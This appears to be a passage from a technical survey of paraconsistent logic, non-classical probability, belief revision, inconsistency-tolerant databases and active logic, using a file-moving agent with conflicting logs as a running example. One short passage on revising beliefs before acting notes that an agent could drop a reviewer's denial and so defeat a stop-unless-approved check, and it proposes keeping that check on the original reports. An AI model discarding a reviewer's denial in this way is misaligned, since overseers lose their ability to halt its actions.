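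*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) explains how an agent can assign credences after changing the logic. The agent divides its credence among possibilities in which a sentence A is only true, only false, or has the middle value. Someone who knew all the facts would have credence 1 in A if it were only true and 0 if it were only false. If A had the middle value, their credence would be 0 if that value means "neither true nor false" (a gap), 1 if it means "both" (a glut), and ½ if it means "half true". The agent's credence in A is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely it considers each possibility.

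For example, let A be "my planner checked this step". Suppose the agent gives 0.5 to A being only true, 0.3 to its being only false, and 0.2 to the middle value:

| Reading of the middle value | A | not-A | Sum | A or not-A | A and not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (K3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Glut (LP) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Half true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Supervaluation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

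In the first three rows, the credences in A and not-A add up to the same total as the credences in "A or not-A" and "A and not-A". The supervaluationist breaks this rule by being certain of "A or not-A" while having credences in A and not-A that total only 0.8. Williams reports a proof that credences of this kind are exactly the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence.

That theory assigns weights to sets of alternatives. Here, evidence that the planner checked the step has a weight of 0.5, evidence that it didn't has 0.3, and evidence that leaves the question open has 0.2. The agent's belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that implies it, which gives the numbers in the last row. *Non-Classical Probabilities for Decision Making in Situations of Uncertainty* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) points out that the theory allows evidence to be incomplete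 but assumes that it isn't misleading. Beliefs in A and not-A can therefore sum to less than 1 but never to more. The theory thus suits a log with missing entries better than one with conflicting entries.

*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (2020) axiomatises probabilities based on FDE, which an agent can use to represent both incomplete and contradictory evidence. For each claim, the agent stores four numbers that sum to 1: belief, disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. Its probability for A is belief plus conflict, and its probability for not-A is disbelief plus conflict, so the two probabilities sum to 1 plus conflict minus uncertainty. If belief is 0.4 and the other three numbers are 0.2 each, the probabilities of A and not-A are 0.6 and 0.4. These sum to 1, as classical probabilities would, because the conflict and uncertainty cancel out. An agent that stored only these two probabilities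 could not tell that its evidence was both incomplete and contradictory.

In *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024), probabilities measure how certain an agent is on the basis of its sources, not how likely an event is. An agent can therefore give "A and not-A" a positive probability without implying that the planner might have both checked and not checked the step.

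### Learning from conflicting reports

These credences also change differently when the agent learns something new. Williams's rule for learning a sentence is to multiply the credence in each possibility by the sentence's value there, then rescale so the total is 1. On the glut reading, learning that the planner checked the step eliminates the 0.3 for "only false" and leaves 0.5 and 0.2, which total 0.7. The credence in not-A falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, instead of to 0.

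If the monitoring routine now reports not-A, the glut is the only possibility left, and the agent becomes certain of both A and not-A. A classical agent that had become certain of A could not apply the usual rule, because it would already have given not-A a probability of 0. The glut agent can apply the rule, but further reports of A or not-A then change nothing. A designer can avoid this with Jeffrey updating, which shifts credence towards a report without making the agent certain of it. Klein and colleagues give a version for FDE.

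### Choosing an action

Caie argues that non-classical credences can guide action in the standard way. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its credence in the relevant state of the world and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The calculation assumes that the states and the available options each form a partition, which means that every possibility belongs to exactly one state and exactly one option.

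On the glut reading, "the planner checked this step" and "the planner did not check this step" are not a partition, because both are true in some possibilities. Suppose that deleting the old files is worth 10 if the planner checked the step and −20 if it didn't, and that keeping them is worth 0. Calculating the value of deletion with the LP credences gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −3, but this counts the conflicting cases twice. Using the K3 credences gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = −1, but this leaves those cases out.

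The correct calculation treats conflict as a third state. If deletion is worth *u* in that state, the total value of deletion is 5 − 6 + 0.2*u*, so deletion is better than keeping the files only if *u* is above 5. When the conflict is only between log entries, the planner either checked the step or didn't, so *u* is above 5 only if the planner checked the step in more than five-sixths of such cases. The logic doesn't supply that proportion, so the designer would have to estimate it from how often the planner and the monitoring routine make mistakes.

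### When do Dutch-book arguments still apply?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers often use this threat to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) extended the argument to several non-classical logics, including paraconsistent ones. As Williams explains the result, an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when its credences are averages of the kind described above, as long as the bets pay out accordingly. For a glut theorist, a bet on a glut must therefore pay in full.

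An agent with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A will pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is true, and 50 cents for the same bet on not-A. If exactly one bet pays out, the agent spends $1.20 to get a dollar and loses 20 cents. But if both bets pay out when A is a glut (both true and false), it might instead gain 80 cents, so it doesn't face a sure loss.

Whether the classical argument applies therefore depends on what settles the bets. The facts settle a bet on what the planner did, and only one side can win, so the agent shouldn't use 0.7 and 0.5 as betting odds, although they may be a good summary of what its records support. No event settles a bet on the liar sentence, so the payout is a matter of convention.

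Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the extended argument works even with matching payouts. In a Dutch book they construct for the "half true" logic, an agent with a credence of ⅓ in a claim sells a bet for 4 that pays 12 if the claim is true and 6 if it is half true. They ask why the agent should consider 4 a fair price. A fair price is normally one at which the agent expects to break even, and here that depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the claim is half true, which a single credence doesn't specify.

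One proposal is for agents to store a separate credence for each truth value so they can calculate the expected payout. This is a good reason for a designer to keep the original figures of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which were also needed to choose an action.

### Revising beliefs before acting

The agent could instead remove the contradiction, then act on the remaining beliefs. The standard theory for this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it.

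AGM can't start from contradictory beliefs, because it represents an agent's beliefs as a set that already contains all their consequences. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024) lists the usual assumptions, including that a belief set contains every classical consequence of its members. An inconsistent belief set therefore contains every sentence, so there is only one such set. An agent with conflicting reports about its planner and one with conflicting reports about the weather would have the same beliefs. *Paradeduction in Axiomatic Formal Systems* (2017) points out that the source of the inconsistency is then impossible to locate, which makes contraction somewhat arbitrary.

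The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that revision should also work for people like the preface writer, whose beliefs are inconsistent but may well be rational. To make these beliefs consistent by removing some, the writer would have to give up either a well-supported claim or a sensible admission of fallibility.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs as a belief too. A designer can instead revise only the sentences the agent has stored, which keeps a conflict about the planner distinct from one about the weather. The agent still needs a way to decide which sentence to remove, and finding the conflicts can take a long time. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so large systems often have to use approximations.

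An agent that uses a paraconsistent logic can safely hold contradictory beliefs temporarily while it revises them. AGM revision normally removes not-A before adding A, so the agent never believes both. A paraconsistent agent can add A first, compare the evidence for the two claims, and then decide which to remove.

Coniglio and colleagues also describe a system that uses the consistency operator ∘ to protect important beliefs. An agent strongly accepts A if it believes both A and ∘A, and it can't remove A without first removing ∘A. In *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026) interpret ∘A as an unwillingness to change one's mind about A. An agent can have this attitude without an opinion on A, for example when A is an unproved mathematical conjecture. Reports from fallible sources are poor candidates for this protection, because if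 an agent believes A and ∘A, also accepting not-A still makes every statement follow.

Most beliefs need something less absolute, such as a ranking by how reluctantly the agent should give them up. Coniglio and colleagues develop a logic that makes such rankings possible by letting logically equivalent sentences replace each other. Most earlier logics with ∘ did not allow this. There is less agreement about which principles paraconsistent revision should follow. Middelburg mentions one very general model in which all of AGM's principles fail.

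If the agent has time to find out which report is wrong, it makes sense to revise its beliefs before acting. If it doesn't, it can keep both reports and choose an action that is acceptable whichever one is right, such as copying the files without deleting the originals. This is better than removing a report just to make its beliefs consistent, since the agent may remove the correct one.

Revision can also defeat the default rule that the agent stops unless it has an approval and no denial. If the agent has both and ranks the approval as more reliable, it may remove the denial, and the check would then let it carry on. To prevent this, the designers could run the check on the original reports and let only the reviewer withdraw a denial.

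## What have contradiction-tolerant databases and reasoners achieved?

A safety check on the original reports needs a store that keeps them even when they conflict. Nuel Belnap's 1977 essay "How a Computer Should Think" describes a computer with such a store. The computer marks each atomic sentence as told true, told false, told both, or told nothing.

These marks are the four values of FDE. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic and Nelson's Paraconsistent Logic N4* (2024) calls FDE an information-based logic, meaning that it determines which conclusions a computer may draw from what it has stored.

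Suppose the file-moving agent marks "my planner checked this step" as "told both" and "the file count is correct" as "told true". FDE then marks the two claims joined by "and" as "told both", and the two joined by "or" as "told true". A question about a server that no report mentions still gets the answer "I don't know", because the conflict affects only the answers that depend on it.

A report of the form "A or B" is harder to store because it doesn't determine how to mark either part. Belnap's computer therefore keeps a set of alternative markings. FDE also has no conditional, so it can't express that one formula follows from another. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem provers, points this out and calls the logic "not very useful". According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, Shapiro and Wand argued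 as early as 1976 that an implication in a question-answering system should also serve as a useful inference rule.

The value "told nothing" covers both claims nobody has reported on yet and claims nobody could ever settle. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) separates them by adding a fifth value for what cannot be known and reading "told nothing" as "not known yet".

### Annotated logic

In annotated logics, which V. S. Subrahmanian introduced in 1987, the mark is part of the sentence itself. As Middelburg explains, an atomic sentence P with the annotation t, written P:t, expresses the belief that P's truth value is *at least* t. In the four-valued version, n is the lowest value, b is the highest, and t and f lie between them. The agent can infer P:b from P:t and P:f together, and can infer either of them from P:b. Negating P:t gives P:f.

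An annotated logic program is a list of if-then rules built from such sentences. The file-moving agent might have these three, where P is "my planner checked this step":

- If P:t, continue.
- If P:f, ask a person.
- If P:b, report a conflict.

With both log entries in the store, the agent has P:b and all three rules apply. The designer probably wanted the first rule to apply only when nothing counts against P. The full logic can express this, because the agent either believes P:f or does not, and Middelburg shows how to define a classical negation for such claims. The first rule's condition becomes "P:t, and it is not the case that P:f".

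However, compound contradictions still cause explosion in annotated logics. Contradictory annotations on P are harmless, but "P:t and Q:t" together with its negation entails everything. The classical negation also has the two properties that, by Beall's proof, make a language trivial once it contains an unrestricted truth predicate. Annotated logics avoid this because their atomic sentences are not about other sentences. A designer therefore could not simply add such a predicate to one and use it for a self-model.

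The annotations can also be finer than four values. For example, each can be a pair of numbers giving the strength of the evidence for and against a claim. If one of a robot's sensors gives (0.8, 0.1) for "the path is clear" and another gives (0.2, 0.7), the combined annotation takes the higher number in each place, (0.8, 0.7). Both numbers are high, so the robot can slow down and look again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robotics, medical expert systems and engineering among the applications of annotated logics, but a list of applications doesn't show whether a robot does better with such a logic than with an ordinary rule for combining sensor readings.

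Other work is at the prototype stage. Han's master's thesis, *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming* (2020), added Belnap's values to a kind of rule-based programming that otherwise treats gluts and gaps in unintuitive ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a 2025 model of paraconsistent logic gates. Engineers use a four-valued logic every day in hardware description languages such as Verilog, but it is not Belnap's, because its two extra values stand for an unknown signal and a disconnected wire.

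### One database, two methods

Description logics are languages for stating how categories are related, for example that every full professor is a professor. Researchers have developed paraconsistent versions since at least 1989. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics*, compare one with its main classical rival, and they use a small university database that contains three facts:

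1. Ann heads the AI group.
2. The AI group is a chair.
3. Ann is an associate professor.

It also contains four rules. Whoever heads a chair is a full professor. The professors are exactly the full and associate professors. No full professor is an associate professor. No professor is a course.

Facts 1 and 2 imply that Ann is a full professor, which contradicts fact 3. Perhaps she has just taken over the group and her promotion is still going through. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that Ann is a course.

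The paraconsistent method keeps two lists for each category, one of things with evidence that they belong to it and one of things with evidence that they don't. The rule "no full professor is an associate professor" puts every full professor on the list against being an associate professor. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest adding the reverse rule, that no associate professor is a full professor. The two rules are equivalent in classical logic, but here only the reverse rule puts every associate professor on the list against being a full professor.

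The classical method uses repairs, which are maximal consistent subsets again, except that the rules stay fixed and only facts can go. Dropping any one of the three facts restores consistency, so there are three repairs. The standard version accepts what holds in every repair and a bolder one what holds in some repair. A third, more cautious than either, uses only the facts that all repairs share. With the reverse rule added, the results are:

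| Claim | Four-valued method | Every repair | Some repair | Shared facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is a full professor | both | no | yes | no |
| Ann is an associate professor | both | no | yes | no |
| Ann is a professor | exactly true | yes | yes | no |
| The AI group is a chair | exactly true | no | yes | no |
| Ann is a course | exactly false | no | no | no |

Here "no" means only that the method doesn't return the claim as an answer. Both main methods conclude that Ann is a professor, and neither concludes that she is a course. In the fourth row, the repair method withholds "the AI group is a chair" because that fact may be the mistake. The four-valued method calls it exactly true because there is no evidence against it, even though it helped to produce the contradiction. So a fact that this method calls exactly true may still be wrong. An agent that knew which records were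 more reliable could do better than either method. If facts 1 and 2 came from a more reliable source than fact 3, Roos's ranking would keep them and conclude that Ann is a full professor.

### What the four values add

Bienvenu and colleagues prove a limitation of earlier paraconsistent query languages. In Horn description logics, whose rules never have an "or" in the conclusion, these languages avoid contradictions by ignoring the rules that would reveal them. They give exactly the answers one would get by deleting every rule of the form "no A is a B" and reasoning classically.

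Their remedy is to let a query ask for a particular truth value. In a larger version of the database, a course on logic is listed as both a graduate course and an obligatory course, which the rules forbid. A plain query for people who teach graduate courses includes Bea, whose only such course is logic. A query for courses that are *exactly* graduate courses returns only Ann's course on formal verification. A query for courses with the value "both" finds entries that need correcting.

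These queries need some care. The answer to whether Bea teaches *some* course that is exactly a graduate course is yes, because the database supports her teaching a graduate course and nothing in it rules out that she also teaches an unlisted one with no conflicting evidence. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore recommend asking for exact values mainly about named things or things the query returns.

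The wording of the rules also matters. In classical logic, "no full professor is an associate professor" is equivalent to "if anyone is both, that is absurd". In the four-valued logic, replacing the first with the second leaves the database with no models, so everything follows from it again. The second wording works like a shriek rule, and could be sensible for "no professor is a course", where a conflict would point to a serious fault.

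Neither repairs nor the four-valued method is always more cautious than the other, even when queries ask for exact values. When a database is consistent, repairs give all the classical answers, whereas the four-valued method can miss some because it lacks disjunctive syllogism. However, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that with Horn rules, the four-valued method gives the classical answers to ordinary queries on a consistent database.

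### Computational cost

If thirty professors were in Ann's position, each with a separate group, and each conflict could be repaired in three ways, there would be 3³⁰ repairs, or about 206 trillion. A program doesn't have to list them all, but the worst case is still hard. Even for DL-Lite, a simple description logic meant for large databases, deciding whether a statement holds in every repair is coNP-complete in the size of the data, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

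The four-valued method needs less computation because it reduces to classical reasoning. The program replaces each category with two new ones, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against, and a classical reasoner then treats these as unrelated. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for DL-Lite, the computation needed grows with the data no faster than for ordinary database queries. For the EL family, whose rules are somewhat richer, it stays polynomial. The four-valued method is harder than classical query answering only for languages with unrestricted "or" and "not", and then only slightly.

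The classical method of using only the facts that all repairs share also takes little computation for DL-Lite. But in Ann's case the repairs share no facts, so the method returns nothing about her. All these results concern worst cases, and a well-written repair program could still be fast on a database with few conflicts.

### Asking a language model to verify and refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer that gets some of its information from a large language model. For each atomic claim, the program sends the model two separate requests. One asks it to verify the claim and the other asks it to refute the claim. The possible results are:

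| Can verify? | Can refute? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | glut |
| no | no | gap |

The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", for example, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer. The system can repeat each request and take a majority vote. A further value covers replies that don't follow the instructions, though none occurred in the experiments.

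Allen and colleagues tested this on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the other from SimpleQA (short factual questions). They compared the two requests with simply asking whether each answer was true, using three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to true and false answers. The program abstained when a model produced a glut or a gap.

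| Test | Models | Score, one request | Score, two requests | Share judged, two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The average gain is about 6 points, but the program gave no verdict on about 46 percent of the questions. The scores with two requests exclude those questions, while the scores with one request include them.

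If we treat macro-F1 as the share of correct verdicts, which is a rough approximation, the large models get about 657 of every 1,000 SimpleQA questions right and 343 wrong with one request. With two requests, they get about 430 right and 154 wrong, and abstain on 416. Abstaining on the same number at random would have left about 384 right and 200 wrong. So the models abstain more often on harder questions, but they also give about 227 fewer correct answers. A stronger test would compare this method with a baseline that abstains equally often, for example when the model reports low confidence. Allen and colleagues argue that these reports are unreliable, but the baseline they use never abstains.

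The method also uses about twice as many tokens and takes 2.5 to 3 times as long. The models it used are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

It is unclear how much a glut reflects the claim itself. In a breakdown of the SimpleQA results by topic, the GPT models produced gluts for 59 percent of claims and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts for about 20 percent and gaps for about 30 percent. Since the questions were the same, much of the difference must come from how each model responds to a request to verify or refute something. An agent that treated every glut as a real conflict of evidence would find conflicts in different claims after changing its language model.

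### The medication test

The second experiment used the complete reasoner. Allen and colleagues gave it 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules false, including "benzodiazepines are not addictive". From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program inferred that Valium is not addictive. It then queried GPT-4o about this conclusion. GPT-4o could refute it but not verify it, so the program recorded a glut.

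The program inferred 712 further statements in this way and found 92 gluts among the resulting 940. Twenty-five came from the conclusion that particular opioids are not addictive, and eleven from the conclusion that particular beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. It also found two gaps, including one for "aspirin is safe for the heart", which is true for some patients and doubtful for others. The run took under 13 minutes, almost all of it spent on the language model, while the forward inference took six milliseconds.

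These gluts are different from those in the first experiment. GPT-4o's answer about Valium contradicted a rule that the researchers had supplied, but GPT-4o didn't contradict itself. Checking rules against a model's answers is a useful way to find errors in a knowledge base, because the false rules here were consistent with each other and an ordinary consistency check would have missed them.

However, one could find the same errors without a paraconsistent logic, by asking the model about each inferred statement and listing the disagreements. The logic matters when the program goes on reasoning with both sides of a disagreement in its store. The test shows little about that, because the inferences came from rules of the form "every P is a Q", and applying such rules one after another doesn't produce arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction anyway. Allen and colleagues list a comparison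 with a classical reasoner as future work. Since they planted errors about well-known drugs, the test also doesn't measure how often the system would catch the mistakes in a real medical database.

### What the soundness and completeness proofs guarantee

The reasoner uses Angell's logic of analytic containment, in which both explosion and excluded middle fail. Its proof procedure is sound and complete, meaning that it can prove every conclusion that follows from the premises and no others. Allen and colleagues show that both properties still hold when a language model supplies the values of atomic claims.

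The proof has two parts. First, the program stores and reuses the model's answer to each claim, so each claim keeps one value. The stored answers then form an ordinary interpretation of the logic, and any inference valid in all ordinary interpretations is valid in this one. Second, any ordinary interpretation can be stored as a table of answers. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same inferences valid.

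This argument does not depend on the answers being right. The theorems would still hold if the program tossed coins for each claim and stored the results. Allen and colleagues say that the guarantee concerns how the reasoner treats the values, not their quality. If the model wrongly verifies that a drug is safe, the reasoner can derive further false conclusions by sound steps.

The guarantee also depends on the program wording each claim faithfully. The model can judge "Valium is addictive" but not "compound7 is addictive". An abbreviated or badly named category may produce a gap even when the model could judge the same claim under a clearer name.

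### Does any of this apply to self-models?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns professors, medicines and other things outside the reasoner. *First Degree Entailment with Group Attitudes and Information Updates* (2019) is the closest formal work to a self-model. It considers databases that contain information about what agents know. Such a database might describe a contradictory state, by recording both that an agent has some piece of information and that it doesn't. It might instead describe contradictory content, by recording that the agent has information both for and against a claim. The logic blocks explosion in both cases and extends to what groups of agents know, which would suit an agent made of several modules. The paper does not test the logic on a working agent.

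The database results may apply to the file-moving agent's ordinary log entries, because "my planner checked this step" is no more paradoxical than "Ann is an associate professor". They don't apply to β, "Alpha does not believe that β is true", because the description logics here classify people and courses and can't refer to their own sentences. For the same reason, the results are no evidence about revenge paradoxes or Löb's theorem.

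Allen and colleagues' method would need changes even for the log entries. A language model's general knowledge doesn't include whether this agent's planner checked a particular step, so the model would probably return a gap. The program could include the log in its request, much as Allen and colleagues propose to add relevant documents. The model would then judge a document about the agent. This is a reasonable way to check a self-model, but it depends on the log being accurate.

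Storing answers permanently is also riskier for a program's beliefs about itself. "My planner has not yet checked step 12" may be true when the program first asks about it and false a minute later. The program can fix this by clearing the outdated answer and asking again, but that isn't enough for a sentence like β, whose truth depends on which answer the program stores.

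## Can an agent notice and repair contradictions in its own reasoning?

To keep its beliefs about itself up to date, a program has to take account of when it formed them. Donald Perlis suspected that many self-referential paradoxes come from leaving time out, and he helped develop a logic that includes it. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin introduced this logic in 1988 as "step logic", and she, Perlis and their colleagues later renamed it active logic. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* lists four features of all active logics: they are situated in time, keep a history, tolerate contradictions and let an agent reason about its own reasoning.

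### Reasoning one step at a time

An ordinary logic fixes all at once what follows from some premises. An active logic works in numbered steps, and the agent believes only what it has derived so far. The rules differ between versions, but Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, give these as typical:

| Rule | At step i | At step i + 1 |
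|---|---|---|
| Clock | It is now step i | It is now step i + 1 |
| Detachment | A, and "if A then B" | B |
| Inheritance | A | A, unless not-A was also present or A was the clock entry |
| Positive introspection | A is in the store | I believed A at step i |
| Negative introspection | A is not in the store | I did not believe A at step i |
| Contradiction | A and not-A | A and not-A were both present at step i |

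Negative introspection takes little computation because the agent only has to look in its store. The agent therefore has perfect access to its beliefs from one step ago, but not to its current ones.

This changes Agent Alpha's paradox. Let β₅ be the sentence "I do not believe β₅ at step 5", and suppose the agent doesn't believe it at step 5. At step 6 the agent concludes that it didn't believe β₅ at step 5, and therefore that β₅ is true. It can then believe β₅ without contradiction, because β₅ is only about step 5. The problem can come back if the agent predicts its own beliefs. If it concludes at step 3 that it won't believe β₅ at step 5, it has a reason to add β₅ at step 4. Inheritance then carries β₅ to step 5, which makes it false.

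### A contradiction about the agent's own past

Suppose the file-moving agent uses an active logic. Let C be "my planner checked the plan" and D be "the old files are safe to delete". The agent has the rule "if C then D".

| Step | Beliefs about the plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | The planner's note arrives |
| 2 | C, D | Detachment gives D |
| 3 | C, D, not-C | The monitoring routine reports that there was no check |
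| 4 | D | The agent notes the contradiction and distrusts both C and not-C |
| 5 | none | The agent withdraws D, which depended on C, and searches its history for a check |
| 6 | not-C | The search finds no check, so the agent reinstates not-C |

The first five rows follow rules from *Active Logics* (Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues). The last row needs an extra rule because active logic leaves the designer to decide which belief to reinstate. Under the rule used here, when two beliefs about the agent's own past conflict, the agent reinstates the one its history supports. This is better than guessing, but if the planner checked the plan before the history began, the agent reinstates the wrong belief.

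The agent can still correctly believe that it believed C at step 2. "I believed C then, and I believe not-C now" is consistent.

The agent is vulnerable at step 4, when it has noted the contradiction but still believes that the old files are safe to delete. The *Alma/Carne* implementation in Purang (2001) fixes this by distrusting both the contradictory beliefs and their consequences. But if the agent deletes files as soon as it believes that deletion is safe, it will delete them at step 2, before the monitoring routine has reported anything.

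### Recording the reasons for beliefs

The agent could withdraw D only because it had a record that D depended on C. Early active logics kept no such record, so an agent using one would drop C and not-C but go on believing D indefinitely. Premises such as Q, "if Q then R" and "if Q then not-R" also caused trouble, because the agent would drop R and not-R, then derive both again from the same premises.

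Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues solved both problems by storing each belief together with the beliefs used to derive it. When the agent finds a contradiction, it distrusts the premises that led to it, along with any conclusion drawn from the distrusted beliefs that has no independent derivation. They proved that if new observations eventually stop, the agent reaches a point after which it never again holds a direct contradiction.

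However, the agent may recover by giving up far too much. If its only observations are P and not-P, it loses both, and without a reinstatement rule it never gets either back. In the example with Q, it gives up all three premises, although dropping any one would have been enough.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues store derivations, an idea they took from truth maintenance systems. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces these systems to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis, which described an independent module that maintains a problem-solving program's beliefs. Like Roos's reasoner, the module records what supports each belief, so it can follow a contradiction back to the original assumptions and give one of them up, along with everything that depended on it.

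Purang objects to using a separate module because the reasoning engine has to wait while the module works, and because deciding which belief is wrong takes the same knowledge and kind of reasoning as any other problem. An active logic does everything in one process, so unrelated work can continue during a repair. That helps an agent holding a conversation, but the benefit is less clear for an agent about to delete files, which probably ought to wait until the repair is finished.

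SNePS, a reasoning system developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo, combines truth maintenance with a paraconsistent logic. *Automatic Belief Revision in SNePS* (Shapiro and Johnson, 2000) describes how it stores each proposition only once and links the entry for not-P directly to the entry for P, so it can easily recognise an explicit contradiction. It then helps the user decide which belief to remove. The next version was meant to remove a belief automatically when the choice was obvious, for instance when the user had ranked the sources by credibility. SNePS could handle about 1,000 terms at the time, and Shapiro and Johnson did not consider it ready for full-scale applications.

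### When an inconsistent store looks consistent

Logicians usually explain what a set of beliefs means by describing the situations in which all of them are true, but there are no such situations for inconsistent beliefs. Anderson and colleagues start instead from the idea that an agent's beliefs seem consistent to it until it notices a contradiction. In their example, Fred believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that if John is from the Midwest, he is unhappy. Fred has never put these beliefs together, so he still has a coherent picture of the world.

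To model this, Anderson and colleagues attach a numerical label to each occurrence of a basic sentence and treat occurrences with different labels as different sentences. If "John is happy" has label 1 in one of Fred's beliefs and label 2 in another, the two beliefs no longer conflict. They call a way of assigning labels an apperception function. At least one such function always makes the agent's beliefs about the world consistent, because a function can give every occurrence its own label.

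A sentence about the world follows in one step if some labelling makes the beliefs consistent and the sentence follows classically from those labelled beliefs once any directly contradictory pairs are removed. An inference rule is sound in this sense if its conclusion always follows from its premises in one step. Explosion is unsound, so the logic is paraconsistent. If the agent's beliefs about the world are consistent and nobody has changed their labels, exactly the classical conclusions follow. Oddly, an agent can soundly infer "it is not now step 5" from "it is now step 5", because it reaches the conclusion a step later.

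This kind of soundness guarantees only that each conclusion fits *some* consistent reading of the agent's beliefs, and two conclusions may need different readings. Suppose the agent believes A, "if A then B" and not-B. One labelling lets it infer B. Another lets it infer "if B then E" from not-B, for any sentence E. No single labelling allows both inferences, and an agent that combined them could derive E.

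Johan Hovold found this problem in an earlier version of the semantics, *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, which removed all the labels after every step. An agent could then reach any sentence E in two steps:

1. Relabel A, so that the beliefs look consistent, and infer "if B then E" from not-B.
2. Remove the labels and relabel not-B instead. A and "if A then B" now give B, and B and "if B then E" give E.

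The 2008 version therefore keeps the labels. Anderson and colleagues say that a practical agent can still remove them after each step, provided it has no rule for inferring "if B then E" from not-B. Their example is an agent with only the clock, contradiction, positive introspection, inheritance and detachment rules. They leave open which larger sets of rules are safe.

A more serious limit for an agent with a self-model is that the labels apply only to beliefs about the world. Anderson and colleagues *assume* that the agent's beliefs about the time and about its own past beliefs are consistent. They also build the language in levels, which rules out β and β₅. Their results cover the conflict over C if we treat C as an ordinary fact about the planner, but not an agent that believes both "I believed C at step 2" and "I did not believe C at step 2". Introspection by lookup should never produce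 that pair, but a damaged history or a mistaken report from another module could.

### The metacognitive loop

Noticing a contradiction is only useful if the agent then does something about it. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes a general method called the metacognitive loop, in which the agent notes that something is wrong, assesses the problem, and guides a response into place.

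The method turns many kinds of failure into contradictions by having the agent record what it expects. Suppose you are waiting in a restaurant for a friend who is due at 12:00, and you reason at one step per minute. At 12:01 you assert that you see your friend, because you expected to. At 12:02 your store contains both "I see my friend" and "I do not see my friend", and at 12:03 you note the contradiction. You then look it up in a list of known problems, find "missed appointment", and pick the first response listed for it, which is to phone. If no known problem matches, you can ask for help, try things at random, put the matter aside or ignore it.

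Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on several systems. The first was a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After it had taken 10,000 actions and learned a good strategy, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. They compared three designs:

| Design | Response to the change | Result |
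|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Keeps learning as before | Does worse the bigger the change |
| Simple loop | Relearns everything after three violated expectations | Beats the standard learner after big changes |
| Sophisticated loop | Chooses between doing nothing, a small adjustment and relearning | Best overall, but weaker after medium-sized changes |

The expectations were about the average reward per turn, the time between rewards and the amount of reward in each square. The time between rewards was very informative, but the average reward was not much use.

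A second system used a neural network to navigate. A monitor recorded each collision and its circumstances, then retrained the network on particular inputs or restarted it with different weights. The system behaved better during training and learned faster.

These two experiments provide good evidence for monitoring but little evidence about logic. A program can compare an expected reward with an actual one without storing a contradiction, and an ordinary numerical threshold might work equally well.

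The third system is closer to the file-moving agent because it reasons about its own earlier interpretation. A user says "send the Boston train to New York". The program picks a train in Boston and sends it, and the user replies "no, send the Boston train to New York". An older dialogue system, TRAINS-96, responded by sending the same train again. The improved system notices the apparent contradiction, infers that it may have picked the wrong train, and sends a different one. If there is no other train in Boston, it asks the user for the train's name. A later version, ALFRED, could also recognise that it didn't know a word, such as "Metro", and ask what it meant. These demonstrations of what the method can do don't measure how often it succeeds.

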